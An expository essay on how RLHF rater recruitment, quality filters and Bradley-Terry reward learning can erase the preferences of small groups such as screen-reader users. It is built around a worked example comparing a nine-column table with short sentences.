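Raters usually have limited time for each task. Sixty-nine percent of respondents to the union survey had to meet an average estimated time per task, and more than half of those said it was often too short to do the task accurately. A worker at the vendor Telus said the company pays only for the estimated time, so ten minutes on a five-minute task earns five minutes' pay. A former worker at Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, said that on some projects a task expires when time runs out and the worker gets nothing.

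A time limit that suits a typical reader is tighter for someone who listens to every word. In Rechkemmer and Yin's survey, 40 percent of disabled respondents had trouble finishing tasks in time more often than "sometimes". They reported this problem more than other respondents did, with a medium effect size. For *Investigating the accessibility of crowdwork tasks on Mechanical Turk*, Uzor, Jacques and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,000 workers, then conducted a second survey and interviews. They found that completion times and task presentation often did not accommodate the needs of disabled workers, some of whom felt anxious or depressed as a result.

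However, Rechkemmer and Yin also report that disabled and non-disabled respondents used about the same proportion of the allowed time on tasks they finished in time. One explanation is that people avoid or abandon tasks that would take them too long, which leaves only the manageable ones in the comparison.

The union survey gives some support to that reading. More than 60 percent of respondents said they skip tasks or pass them on at least occasionally because the estimated time is too short, and 33 percent do so often every week. Someone else, probably someone faster, then judges the skipped item. A screen-reader user is likely to skip a pair of long answers with wide tables, so even a pool with several blind raters could end up with mostly sighted judgements on those answers. Rushing may also change the labels of people who complete the task.

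### The rating page

Pages that ask raters to compare two items often show them side by side. Kirn Gill II, who rates search results for Google through Telus, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the two sets of results appear this way. A screen-reader user normally hears all of one item before the other and has to remember the first or go back to it. People who magnify the text may fit only one item on the screen.

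The controls can be a greater obstacle than the layout. For *The Crowd Work Accessibility Problem*, Swaminathan, Hara and Bigham (2017) used an automated checker to test the first page of each of 100 Mechanical Turk surveys against Level A of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines 2.0, the most basic of the standard's three levels. Two of the 100 complied.

In 95 surveys, the page didn't give software the name, purpose or value of a control, and in 93 it didn't connect a control with its description. A sighted person sees the word "Gender" beside two round buttons and knows what they are for. If the page's code doesn't link the word to the buttons, a screen reader may announce only that there are buttons. On a rating page with the same fault, a blind rater could know which answer they prefer but not which button records it. Fifty-six surveys had no submit button, which makes the form harder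 to send for people who navigate by keyboard, including many with limited use of their hands.

Swaminathan and colleagues also checked 12 transcription tasks by hand. Only one labeled its form fields properly, and people using a keyboard without a mouse could not complete five. One audio task gave all its instructions in an image with no text version, although a blind person could have done the listening and typing.

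Some of the 98 percent of surveys that failed may still have been usable, because an automated checker counts each breach of the standard without testing whether a person can get past it. Some breaches are minor. Thirty-four surveys, for instance, did not declare what language they were in. The percentage also cannot be applied to the pages on which people rate AI answers today. The audit is almost ten years old and covers surveys that many different customers had posted, whereas large AI companies and their vendors often build one tool for thousands of raters, where a single unlabeled button would affect every comparison.

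There is some evidence that the problem is avoidable. Rechkemmer and Yin ran their own survey through the same automated checker before posting it and asked respondents at the end about any difficulties. As far as they could tell, nobody had trouble accessing it. Anyone who could not open the survey would not have reached that question, but 25 people with difficulty seeing did complete it.

### Staying in the pool

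A rater can also lose the job because of a badly built task. Zyskowski and colleagues warn that the way platforms organize work may shut disabled workers out and damage their reputations. Workers could not filter tasks by required abilities, such as seeing or hearing, so they might accept a task before finding out that they could not do it.

A low score can then lead to suspension. Thirty-one percent of respondents to the union survey had been suspended, and 88 percent of those were unpaid during the suspension. Vendors often use automated systems to flag workers who miss a target, and 86 percent of respondents found the targets somewhat or very unclear. A former Outlier worker was suspended for three months before a manager stepped in. If a blind rater pressed the wrong unlabeled button several times, the system would record poor work, and the rater might never learn which answers had counted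 against them.

In Rechkemmer and Yin's survey, 38 percent of the disabled workers needed another person's help more often than "sometimes" to complete a task. Getting such help is riskier in commercial rating work, because many vendors require workers to sign nondisclosure agreements. A rater who asks a sister to read column headings aloud may be breaking the contract.

### People who have only a phone

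Most crowd workers use a desktop or laptop computer at home, and some projects, such as PRISM and Mercor's generalist work, require one. Research teams may have good reasons for this requirement, since two long answers fit badly on a small screen and a project is easier to run when everyone sees the same layout.

Requiring a computer also selects labelers by income. For a labeler in Nairobi on $200 a month, a computer is a major purchase, and electricity and internet access add to the cost. People who can't afford these may still use an AI assistant on a phone every day, and many of them could judge its answers there, one at a time, as they normally read them. If the project accepts only computers, people who can see only two of the table's nine columns at once can't give it a lower rating for that.

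## How far do a rater's own circumstances show in the label?

How far a rater's circumstances show in the label depends partly on what the developer asks for. Suppose the blind rater from the phone-contract example has got the job and is comparing the nine-column table with the four short sentences. If the developer asks which answer the rater prefers, they will probably pick the sentences. If the developer specifies that a good comparison lists every fee side by side, the same rater may pick the table to meet that standard, and the label then won't reflect how they read.

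### Three roles for a rater

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles that raters' judgements can play. Under the extension model, raters apply the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to look at. Under the evidence model, they supply information the designers lack, about facts, such as whether a dosage is correct, or about what a community thinks. Under the authority model, their judgements count because of who the raters are. A random or representative group can act as a small legislature for the public if the designers agree to follow its decisions.

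The blind rater's vote for the four sentences should be interpreted differently in each case. Under the extension model, the rater is supposed to predict what the designers would have said, so if they wanted a table, the vote is a mistake and they can freely overrule it. Coyne argues that complaints about an unrepresentative pool of raters are misplaced under this model. A developer who wants more of its own judgement would expect to hire people who resemble its staff.

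Under the evidence model, the value of the vote depends on the question. If the designers want to know what most users like, the blind rater's vote counts the same as any other. But if they want to know whether someone listening to the answer can find the cheapest contract, one blind rater is better informed than ten sighted ones. Coyne draws here on standpoint epistemology, the view that people in a particular situation often know things about it that outsiders miss. A developer looking for possible harms therefore needs raters from many situations, even if the mix doesn't match the population.

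Under the authority model, raters need no special knowledge. Their votes count because they belong to a group that represents the public. But a random sample can easily miss a small minority. About 2 percent of the workers in Rechkemmer and Yin's survey had difficulty seeing, and at that rate a random sample of ten raters would include none of them about four times in five. Coyne mentions the view that small minorities should have some influence even when they would normally be too few to get a place.

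Coyne would leave matters of style largely to the designers. There is no factually correct answer to whether an assistant should sound excited or neutral, and a company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks. That seems reasonable for tone but less so for the table, because sighted designers are badly placed to know whether a person can find a price in it by listening, which is a matter of fact.

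It would also help to split broad qualities such as helpfulness into separate questions, each with its own raters and rules, as Coyne recommends. A developer could ask trained staff which layout suits the product, and ask screen-reader users whether they found the price.

### What the instructions ask for

OpenAI's InstructGPT project followed the extension model. As Coyne points out, its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they answered raters' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. For their helpful-and-harmless data, Anthropic's researchers instead mostly "let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit." Coyne classes this as evidence, along with DeepMind's Sparrow, whose raters checked answers against rules such as not offering financial advice.

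Meta's Community Alignment project went further in asking for raters' individual opinions. Its instructions, which *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reproduces, told raters to "rely solely on your own opinion and personal preferences" and to ignore what the company or other people might value. A blind rater who followed them would have good reason to choose the four sentences.

But the instructions also encouraged raters to think of preferences as values. The researchers asked them to talk to the model about something important to them, such as work, religion, family or politics. The researchers also used a model to generate the project's ready-made prompts, and told it to avoid several sensitive subjects, including physical and mental health. Raters could still raise their health in their own prompts. They could also choose an answer because it was easy to read, though nothing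 in the instructions suggested that the project wanted this kind of preference.

Many instructions don't make the rater's role clear. InstructGPT's raters had to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne argues that a person reading this could not tell whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own view. Different raters would then choose differently, which Coyne suggests may partly explain why they so often disagree. Coyne calls for experiments on how instructions change the way people approach the task.

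A screen reader changes the form of a labeling task, and related experiments suggest that such changes can affect the labels. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026) describes one that compared five designs for the same task. Depending on the design, raters marked between 52 and 59 percent of items as offensive language and between 27 and 34 percent as hate speech. The differences are moderate and come from the task's form alone.

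### How quality checks remove unusual labels

Developers usually check raters' work, sometimes by comparing it with the researchers' own answers. According to Coyne, OpenAI used 75 percent agreement as a soft cut-off when it chose raters for InstructGPT, so some people below that level may still have been chosen.

An applicant can fail such a test because of a valid preference. Suppose a developer gives applicants 100 pairs that its researchers have already judged. In 70 pairs, the answers differ in accuracy or tone, and a blind applicant agrees with the researchers on 63. In the other 30, the answers differ mainly in layout, and the applicant agrees on 9. The applicant fails with a total of 72. If only 20 of the 100 pairs had been about layout, the same rates of agreement would have produced a passing score of 78. In either case, the developer would see only the total and would have no reason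 to think that the disagreements had anything in common.

Under the extension model, the developer is not wrong to reject this applicant. The filter becomes a problem when the same developer says that its raters represent the public or bring in new information. Coyne calls this self-defeat, because one part of the process undoes another. Testing raters for agreement makes sense when a question has one right answer, but not when the aim is to record how people differ.

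A comprehension check, such as the one DeepMind used for Sparrow, tests whether a rater has understood the task. This seems fairer to people with unusual preferences, but it can exclude someone who finds dense text difficult and who may be especially good at noticing when an answer is too dense. Simpler instructions would reduce this risk. Eckman and colleagues recommend a tenth-grade reading level or lower, with definitions on the screen rather than behind a link.

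Community Alignment used checks that allow for more differences in taste. In 9.4 percent of the training tasks, only one answer was relevant to the prompt. If the prompt asked for a school science essay, the other answers might be a recipe, a joke and text about booking a cruise. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that the project removed people who failed two or more of these tests. Raters can pass them whatever they think of tables, as long as the page works with their equipment.

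Auditors also graded the raters' written explanations of their choices, and the project removed raters who repeatedly wrote poor explanations or seemed to have used AI tools to write them. This was a reasonable precaution against careless work, but it could also count against raters who have dyslexia or difficulty typing, even if their choices were sound.

Yet these explanations, which accompany 44 percent of the comparisons, are one of the few places where a rater's circumstances could appear directly. If a rater writes that they lost their place in the table while listening to it, a researcher doesn't have to guess why they chose the other answer.

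Anthropic selected raters mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. It did not filter them by agreement, apart from banning a small number whose work was very poor. That would keep the blind rater's preference for sentences in the data, though selecting for sophisticated conversation probably favors people who write fluently.

### Noise, ambiguity and real difference

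Two raters may disagree about the phone answers for several reasons. One may have pressed the wrong button. This is noise, variation that is unrelated to the rater's view of the answers and might go the other way next time. Or the raters may have read the question differently, with one taking "cheapest" to mean the lowest monthly price and the other the lowest total cost. This is ambiguity, which a clearer prompt would reduce. Or they may have understood the question in the same way but need different things from the answer. This is a real difference, which neither more care nor a clearer prompt would remove.

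Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, give a statistical version of these distinctions. They borrow it from survey research, where a person's reported hours of television differ from the true figure by some error. In its basic form, their model breaks a label into four parts:

Y = μ + β + ρ + σ

Y is the label the rater gives, and μ is the item's true value. β is the error that comes from the item itself, as with the sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", which leaves open whether the bird or the cage can talk. ρ covers the rater's stable tendencies, such as expertise or a habit of favoring one label. σ covers whatever changes from one occasion to the next, such as tiredness, hunger or a noisy room.

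This version assumes that every item has one true label, so the blind rater's steady preference for sentences counts as error and belongs in ρ, alongside carelessness and lack of expertise. In another version from Chew and colleagues, the true label can differ from person to person, so the preference is part of what the researchers are trying to measure. Chew and colleagues also offer a test of which version fits a given dataset better.

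To separate the parts, researchers need labels that overlap:

- If one rater judges the same item twice, any difference between the two labels reflects σ.
- If many raters judge the same item, researchers can see whether the item divides people.
- If each rater judges many items, researchers can see whether a person leans the same way throughout.

A multilevel model uses all this information at once. It treats each label as belonging to both an item and a rater, and estimates how much of the variation in labels comes from each. Researchers can then add facts about the raters, such as age, and see how much of the variation between raters those facts explain.

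Suppose stable differences between raters make up 20 percent of all variation in the labels, and age, gender and education account for a tenth of those differences. Demographics would then explain 2 percent of the variation. Another 18 percent would come from lasting differences between raters that nobody had recorded, which could include whether they use a screen reader.

Even this model could miss the blind rater's effect on the labels. They may agree with everyone else about accuracy, tone and safety, and differ only on wide tables. Their ratings would then look ordinary when averaged over all items. Chew and colleagues' full model adds a component for this kind of interaction between rater and item, which they call relational alignment. They found evidence for it, and for the effects of items, raters and situations, in a dataset where several people judged how pairs of sentences relate.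 To find such an effect here, researchers would need to know which answers contain tables and have enough labels from people who listen to them.

Most preference datasets have too few raters per item for this analysis. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* lists one rater per prompt for both Anthropic's data and PRISM. According to Eckman and colleagues, large labeling projects typically collect about three labels per item. Community Alignment has at least ten raters for each of 2,582 prompts and its set of answers, which is enough to see whether people disagree about an item. The older DICES dataset also has several raters per conversation, but they judged safety rather than which answer they preferred.

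### How much do demographics explain?

People often disagree even when their backgrounds are similar. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, asked 33 people on a graduate computer science course to judge 720 items from Anthropic's dataset, with two people on each item and deliberately general instructions. When asked to choose between two answers or state no preference, the two raters gave the same response 59 percent of the time. The figure was 81 percent when cases where only one rater had no preference also counted as agreement.

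The same students also scored each answer separately, at a different time. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that the answer a student scored higher matched the student's direct choice only 60 percent of the time. The sets of items that divided raters most overlapped by about a quarter between the two formats. Disagreement therefore depended more on the task than on the items. A study that found 40 percent disagreement between blind and sighted raters would need to show that this exceeded the ordinary level before attributing it to how the raters read.

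Raters' demographics make some difference to their labels. Eckman and colleagues cite POPQUORN, a dataset that Pei and Jurgens (2023) built to measure how annotators' characteristics influence their ratings, including ratings of how offensive a comment is. If those characteristics are related to the labels, a different group of raters will produce different data and a different model.

Even where older and younger raters differ on average, knowing a rater's age may not help much in predicting their next label. Inferring an individual's behavior from a group average is known as the ecological fallacy. Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) trained models to predict how individual raters would label toxic comments, and adding the raters' demographic groups did not significantly improve the predictions.

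*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports a similar result from a survey of about 15,000 people in five countries. Participants chose between four answers to everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing. Three of the four were AI-generated answers that the researchers had curated by hand to express different values, such as tradition or individual choice. Preferences varied widely within each country, but the overall pattern was similar across countries. Recruiting from all five countries would therefore have added less variety on these prompts than one might expect.

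The strongest evidence for stability comes from *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), which uses about 23,000 judgements from 550 raters, with ten raters on each of 2,262 scenarios. In each scenario, someone asks for advice on a dilemma, and the rater picks the better of two actions. One expresses a trait such as empathy or assertiveness, and the other does the opposite.

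On average, the groups made very similar choices. Men and women each picked the assertive action 49 percent of the time, and so did raters from the US and England. American, English and other raters all picked the empathetic action 42 percent of the time. Age made slightly more difference, with raters under 35 choosing empathy 47 percent of the time and those aged 45 to 54 choosing it 41 percent of the time. Most of the raters lived in the US or the UK, so the study provides little evidence about people elsewhere. But for the groups it covers, it is good evidence that a different balance of ages or genders would not have changed the overall results much.

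### Would the same hold for ability?

Taubenfeld and colleagues report age, gender and nationality, but not disability, income or device, so their results can't show directly whether people with different abilities choose alike. There is also reason to doubt that the stability would carry over to preference data.

Two groups can have the same average even if they made opposite choices. If one group chose the assertive action in every work scenario and no family scenario, and another did the reverse, both could average 50 percent. The published figures compare averages for each trait, so they don't show whether this happened. The same could happen with layout, where blind and sighted raters might choose the longer answer equally often but for different prompts.

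Raters also had little to read, only a dilemma of a few sentences and two short actions. A screen-reader user can listen to that quickly, and someone with a small phone can fit most of it on the screen. Even if the researchers had recorded disability and found no differences, the result would apply to advice about confronting a colleague, and a developer could learn very little from it about nine-column tables.

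On the other hand, the study shows that raters can consider a user's circumstances when the prompt mentions them. In one scenario, someone sees an offer for a cheap trip to Iceland that expires in five minutes but hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. Everyone who rated it thought the person should wait, and a rater doesn't have to be poor to see the risk. But the person asking about phone contracts didn't mention a screen reader, so a sighted rater would have to think of that on their own.

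A rater's abilities may well make no difference to most labels. Many comparisons depend on whether an answer is correct, and blind and sighted raters have the same reasons to prefer the correct one. The effect may be limited to a small share of pairs, where the answers are similar in content but differ in length, layout or assumptions about the reader. An average over the whole dataset would then make the effect look negligible, even if it decided nearly all of those labels.

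*Diverging Preferences*, by Zhang and colleagues, sorts disagreements in preference data into four broad sources: unclear tasks, the style of the answers, refusals to answer, and rater error. Disagreements caused by a rater's equipment or eyesight would probably fall under style, along with those caused by ordinary taste. The best way to separate these causes would be to have disabled and non-disabled people judge the same answers, and to record how each person read them.

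The answers would also have to differ in layout or reading level. Community Alignment found that models often gave four answers with much the same values, so it prompted a model to produce answers representing "diverse values". The prompt included no instruction to vary how the answers read.

### Raters who contradict themselves

A label can also fail to reflect any settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for cases where the same person gave different scores to the same or similar material. They used PRISM and PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, and counted a gap of at least 15 points as inconsistent. About 20 percent of the pairs they compared in PRISM and about 36 percent in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

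Some of the gaps were very large. One person in PRISM scored an identical exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, someone gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing.

Ghafouri and colleagues sort such responses into four types. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no real opinion but responds because the task requires it. A constructed preference is formed on the spot from whatever seems important to the person. A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the task or from the person misunderstanding it. The remaining responses are genuine preferences, though these may not be fully settled.

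Researchers examined 44 cases in PRISM where a participant scored the same answer to the same prompt inconsistently. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as genuine. These classifications are judgements based largely on the content, since nobody asked the participants why their scores had changed. Participants also scored answers alongside others, so a plain greeting could reasonably get a lower score next to a better one.

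In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the rest. Filtering out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6 percent of cases. The filter therefore made the data stricter as well as more consistent, an effect that a developer who saw it as routine cleaning could miss.

It isn't clear that the new verdicts are better, because a consistent rater can still be wrong about harm. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model trained on the data. They also found that demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioral traits explained little or none of the variation in inconsistency, so developers can't easily screen for it by type of person. Such broad traits would also be unlikely to capture temporary circumstances such as a headache, a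 bad connection or a child in the room.

For the blind rater, a consistency filter is probably safer than an agreement filter, because it compares people with themselves. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "usable by ear" will label consistently and pass. Ghafouri and colleagues warn of a related problem, which is that a consistency check won't reveal when raters are measuring different things. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third something they can act on, and each can be perfectly consistent.

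The filter could still go wrong if a rater's working conditions vary. A table may read smoothly one day and lose its headings after an update to the rating page. A person with a fluctuating illness may manage a long answer in the morning but not in the evening. These raters' changing scores would look like indifference, even though each score accurately recorded what the rater could use at the time.

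### Tiredness, stress and mood

Random lapses in attention tend to cancel out as labels accumulate, but other temporary effects follow a pattern. Eckman and colleagues describe how a rater's judgement of one item can shift towards or away from the previous item, and how label quality can fall during a session. They recommend showing items to each rater in a different random order, so that the same items don't always come last.

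*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that working conditions could also move many raters in the same direction. It proposes that people under long-term strain may come to prefer answers that comfort the user immediately and validate feelings without reservation. This hypothesis is plausible because mood affects judgement in other settings, but there is no direct evidence that preference raters' choices have changed in this way. Most of the evidence on strain comes from content moderators and people who label harmful material.

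Suppose that raters under strain produce a share f of the labels, and that strain raises their probability of choosing the comforting answer by δ. The overall rate of comforting choices then rises by f × δ. If 20 percent of labels come from strained raters and strain adds 15 percentage points, the overall rate rises by 3 points, for example from 50 to 53 percent. Hiring more raters under the same conditions would not reduce this increase.

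Shared conditions would also make a pool of raters less informative than its size suggests. If raters work for the same vendor, with the same targets and material, their judgements may be correlated. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard survey formula, 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number of people in each cluster and ρ measures how alike their judgements are. With clusters of 200 and a ρ of 0.1, the result is 20.9. A workforce of 1,000 then provides about as much information as 48 independent raters (1,000 divided by 20.9). The inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured ρ among preference raters.

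Developers could test this hypothesis. If it is right, raters' liking for comforting answers should increase as they see more distressing material, and it should be strongest for prompts about trauma or loneliness. Choices that stayed stable over time, after allowing for changes in topics, models and instructions, would weaken the hypothesis. Outside researchers can't run the most direct test because it requires each rater's history of assignments.

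Developers could use the same records to tell temporary conditions from lasting ones. A tired sighted rater and a rested blind rater may both choose the four short sentences over the table, and a developer might want to discount the tired rater's choice but keep the blind rater's. Timestamps and rater identifiers would help, because the tired rater's preference for short answers should grow during a shift and fade after a break, while the blind rater's should be there from the first item of the day.

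## How does reward learning lose the needs of a small or absent group?

Suppose the labels accurately record what each rater prefers. A blind rater has marked four short sentences as better, most sighted raters have marked a nine-column table as better, and the developer has kept every label. The trained assistant may still write tables for everyone, because one reward model has to represent all these people and the prompts may never have mentioned a screen reader.

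### The Bradley-Terry model

Reward models commonly use a formula for paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. As Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, explain, each answer has a reward r, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

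This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50 percent, a difference of 1 gives 73 percent, and a difference of 2 gives 88 percent. After that the curve flattens. A difference of 5 gives 99.3 percent, so raising it to 12 adds less than one percentage point.

Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If many raters compare the same two answers, the best fit is the difference in reward for which the formula predicts their actual split. When 73 percent choose the table, its fitted reward is 1 unit higher than the other answer's.

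The formula suits one person whose choices waver, or many people who want the same thing and waver independently. A developer who fits it to choices from people who want different things treats their lasting differences as wavering.

### Nine sighted raters and one screen-reader user

In the phone-contract example, nine in ten raters might find the table a little handier than the sentences and gain 1 unit from it. The other one in ten uses a screen reader, can't find the cheapest contract in the table, and loses 12 units. The table's average effect is then 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 12 = −0.3, so the group as a whole would do better with the sentences.

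The developer sees only the raters' choices. By the formula, the sighted raters choose the table 73 percent of the time, and the screen-reader user almost never does. The pooled share is 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.000006, or about 66 percent. The reward difference that reproduces this share is ln(0.658 / 0.342), or +0.65. The reward model therefore scores the table higher, although the table's average effect is negative.

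If the pool had no screen-reader users, the fitted difference would be +1.0. Including them cuts the table's lead by about a third, but the table still scores higher.

How badly the table serves screen-reader users makes almost no difference to its share of the pooled choices. If their loss were 2 units instead of 12, that share would be 67 percent instead of 66, and if it were 120, the share would still be 66. Once a person never chooses the table, a larger loss can't change their choices. Screen-reader users would have to make up about 32 percent of the pool for the sentences to win, but the table does more harm than good on average once they exceed one in thirteen, or about 8 percent.

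The example assumes that one person's gains and losses can be compared with another's, which is disputable. In the Bradley-Terry model, a unit measures how consistently a person chooses, and people can be very consistent about trivial things. A sighted rater who always rejects answers with exclamation marks would seem to have a large stake in punctuation. The blind rater's choices therefore can't show how much the table harms them, and the figure of 12 units is an assumption. Someone who rejects such comparisons can ignore the figure of −0.3, but the pooled score still doesn't show how badly the table fails any individual.

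Averaging the true effects would not always help the minority either. If only 2 percent of the pool used screen readers, close to the share of Rechkemmer and Yin's respondents who had difficulty seeing, the table's average effect would be +0.74. A developer who knew exactly how much each user gained or lost, but had to give everyone the same answer, would still choose the table based on that average.

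### How training turns a lead into a habit

The next stage of training makes the table's lead much larger. The penalty for straying from the starting model has a strength that researchers write as β (unrelated to the β in Chew and colleagues' model of labels). In theory, the best trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to

starting probability × e^(reward / β)

If β = 0.2 and the starting model is equally likely to write the table or the sentences, the odds of a table after training are e^(0.65 / 0.2), or about 26 to 1. The assistant then writes the table about 96 percent of the time, although two-thirds of the raters' choices favored it. If training had used the true average effect of −0.3, the assistant would have written the table only 18 percent of the time.

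At β = 1, the assistant would reproduce the raters' split of 66 to 34. Smaller values make it favour the majority's choice more strongly. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.1 for ordinary DPO and describes it as a common default. DPO has the same theoretical optimum, so the share of tables would reach 99.9 percent at β = 0.1.

At β = 0.2, a model trained on ratings from a pool with no screen-reader users would produce tables 99 percent of the time. If one rater in ten uses a screen reader, that falls by only three points, to 96 percent.

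Filtering can widen the table's lead before this stage begins. Suppose the developer has three random raters judge each pair and keeps only the pairs on which they all agree, as the recipe in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* would do in practice. All three choose the table 28 percent of the time and the sentences 4 percent of the time. The table then wins 88 percent of the remaining pairs, and the fitted difference triples to about +1.96.

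Real training doesn't reach the theoretical optimum exactly, and the starting model is rarely equally likely to give either kind of answer. If it wrote nine answers as tables for every one in sentences, perfectly balanced preference data would not change that ratio.

Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) argue in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* that one popular training method favors common preferences. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) generates several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the batch's average. If some people's preferences are harder to satisfy, an answer that is good by their standards may still score below that average, so training discourages it. The researchers instead compared each answer with past scores for the same preference group. Accuracy rose from 63.8 to 65.8 percent in a test of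 predicting which of four films a person would watch next. This small gain is an average over all users, so it doesn't show how much any minority had been losing.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

The phone example is one case of a general result from Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not in the data used to train the reward model. A rater's screen reader is hidden context if the data contain only the prompt, the two answers and the choice. So are the rater's income, a bad mood and how they understood the instructions.

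A reward model trained on preferences pooled from different raters provably ranks answers by their Borda count. In a Borda election, voters rank the candidates, and a candidate earns a point for every rival ranked below it. An AI answer's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to another answer, averaged over the possible alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward model flexible enough to fit it, and comparison pairs drawn evenly from all possible answers.

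A Borda count scores each answer by its position in each person's ranking and ignores how far apart the answers are. If a blind rater ranks an answer formatted as a table last out of ten, it gets the same score from that rater whether it is slightly worse than the ninth or completely unusable. A need that few raters have therefore gets little weight, however severe it is.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary assistant for college applicants. Most of its customers are well-off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the assistant mention the grant less. This saves most users a few lines of reading, but a poorer student may never learn how to afford college. Mentioning the grant does more good on average but has the lower Borda count.

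A reward model trained on pooled preferences still ranks answers by average benefit if context missing from the data affects every answer in the same random way, as general carelessness might. Using a screen reader affects answers unequally, because it makes wide tables much harder to follow but not short sentences.

With more than two answers, Borda counts can also favor a compromise that few people want. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, imagine three equally large groups of readers. One strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third mildly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries both have a higher average reward than medium ones, but DPO narrowly ranks medium first.

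A reward model's ranking of answers can depend on which other answers the raters saw. In another of their examples, two groups disagree about the best of three answers. When the third answer's share of the data rises from 2 to 4 percent, the winner switches from one group's favorite to the other's, and collecting more data doesn't prevent this. Since the developer's own models usually write the candidate answers, the kinds of answers those models tend to write can help determine which group's favorite wins.

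*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites the qualification that RLHF instead follows the majority on each pair if a single rater labels each comparison. This would not help the screen-reader user, since the table wins under either rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists minority erasure and strategic voting among the failures to expect from Borda-like pooling. For example, a blind rater who understood the rule could mark down a well-written rival to help the sentences win, and the developer would mistake this for an honest opinion.

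### Why more comparisons don't recover the loss

If every rater contributes one anonymous choice, more data would not reveal the screen-reader user's stake. The table would also get a 66 percent share in a pool where all ten raters like it slightly, by 0.65 units each. The two pools produce identical data, although the table harms the first on average and benefits the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons cannot always identify the answer with the highest average benefit. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) adds that comparisons leave out the rater's reasons, which might have distinguished the two pools.

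Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, say that the fitted reward belongs to a "mythical user". In the phone example, this user prefers the table by 0.65 units. No rater in the pool has that preference, since nine prefer the table by 1 unit and the tenth prefers the alternative by 12.

They measure the harm as distortion, the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit users actually get. If each person's worse answer counts as zero, the sentences give 1.2 units of benefit per person on average, and the table gives 0.9. The distortion is 1.33, so users get three-quarters of the achievable benefit.

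It can be much worse. Let k be the largest reward difference that anyone could have between two answers. With many possible answers and one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k / 2) × (1 + e^−k) / (1 − e^−k)

For k = 12, the best method's distortion is about 6, so in the worst case it achieves only a sixth of the available benefit. Standard RLHF has a weaker guarantee, and its distortion can grow exponentially with k when training must stay close to the starting model.

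The proof relies on a minority with a large stake. In the phone example, the choices would split evenly if 32 percent of raters used screen readers. Judging from the data, people would appear not to care about layout, even though the table left each screen-reader user about 3 units worse off.

The same reasoning applies to rankings of finished models. Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena fitted one Bradley-Terry model to votes from people with very different tasks, so the top-ranked AI model might not be the one that helps users most on average.

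A good average can also hide a badly served group. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) note that the best known guarantee covers the population as a whole but not the groups within it. They add that the more reliably people choose what they prefer, the less their choices show how strongly they prefer it. If all nine sighted raters chose the table every time, the table's fitted lead would be 2.2 units, more than double what any of them gains.

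Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever holds the most extreme preferences could be "quite dangerous". Some users may desperately want an answer that flatters them or helps them hurt someone. A developer who wants to give severe needs more weight must judge which strong preferences reflect a need, and comparisons don't contain that information.

### Needs that no prompt mentions

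So far, every rater has judged answers to the same bare question about phone contracts. A reward model scores an answer together with its prompt, so it can learn to score the same table differently under different prompts. If the question begins "I use a screen reader", that fact is no longer hidden. The model could learn to score the table 1 unit higher in general and 12 units lower after those words.

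A reward model can directly learn to favor answers in sentences for blind users only from pairs whose prompts say the user is blind. Lambert's *Preference Data* makes the same point about training a model to follow precise instructions, such as starting every sentence of a poem with the letter g. A developer can generate one poem with the instruction and one without, but the prompt stored with the pair must include the instruction. Otherwise the model learns that people like poems full of g's. If a blind rater prefers an answer in sentences but the prompt doesn't mention blindness, the choice is evidence that sentences are sometimes better, but it doesn't show which users they are better for.

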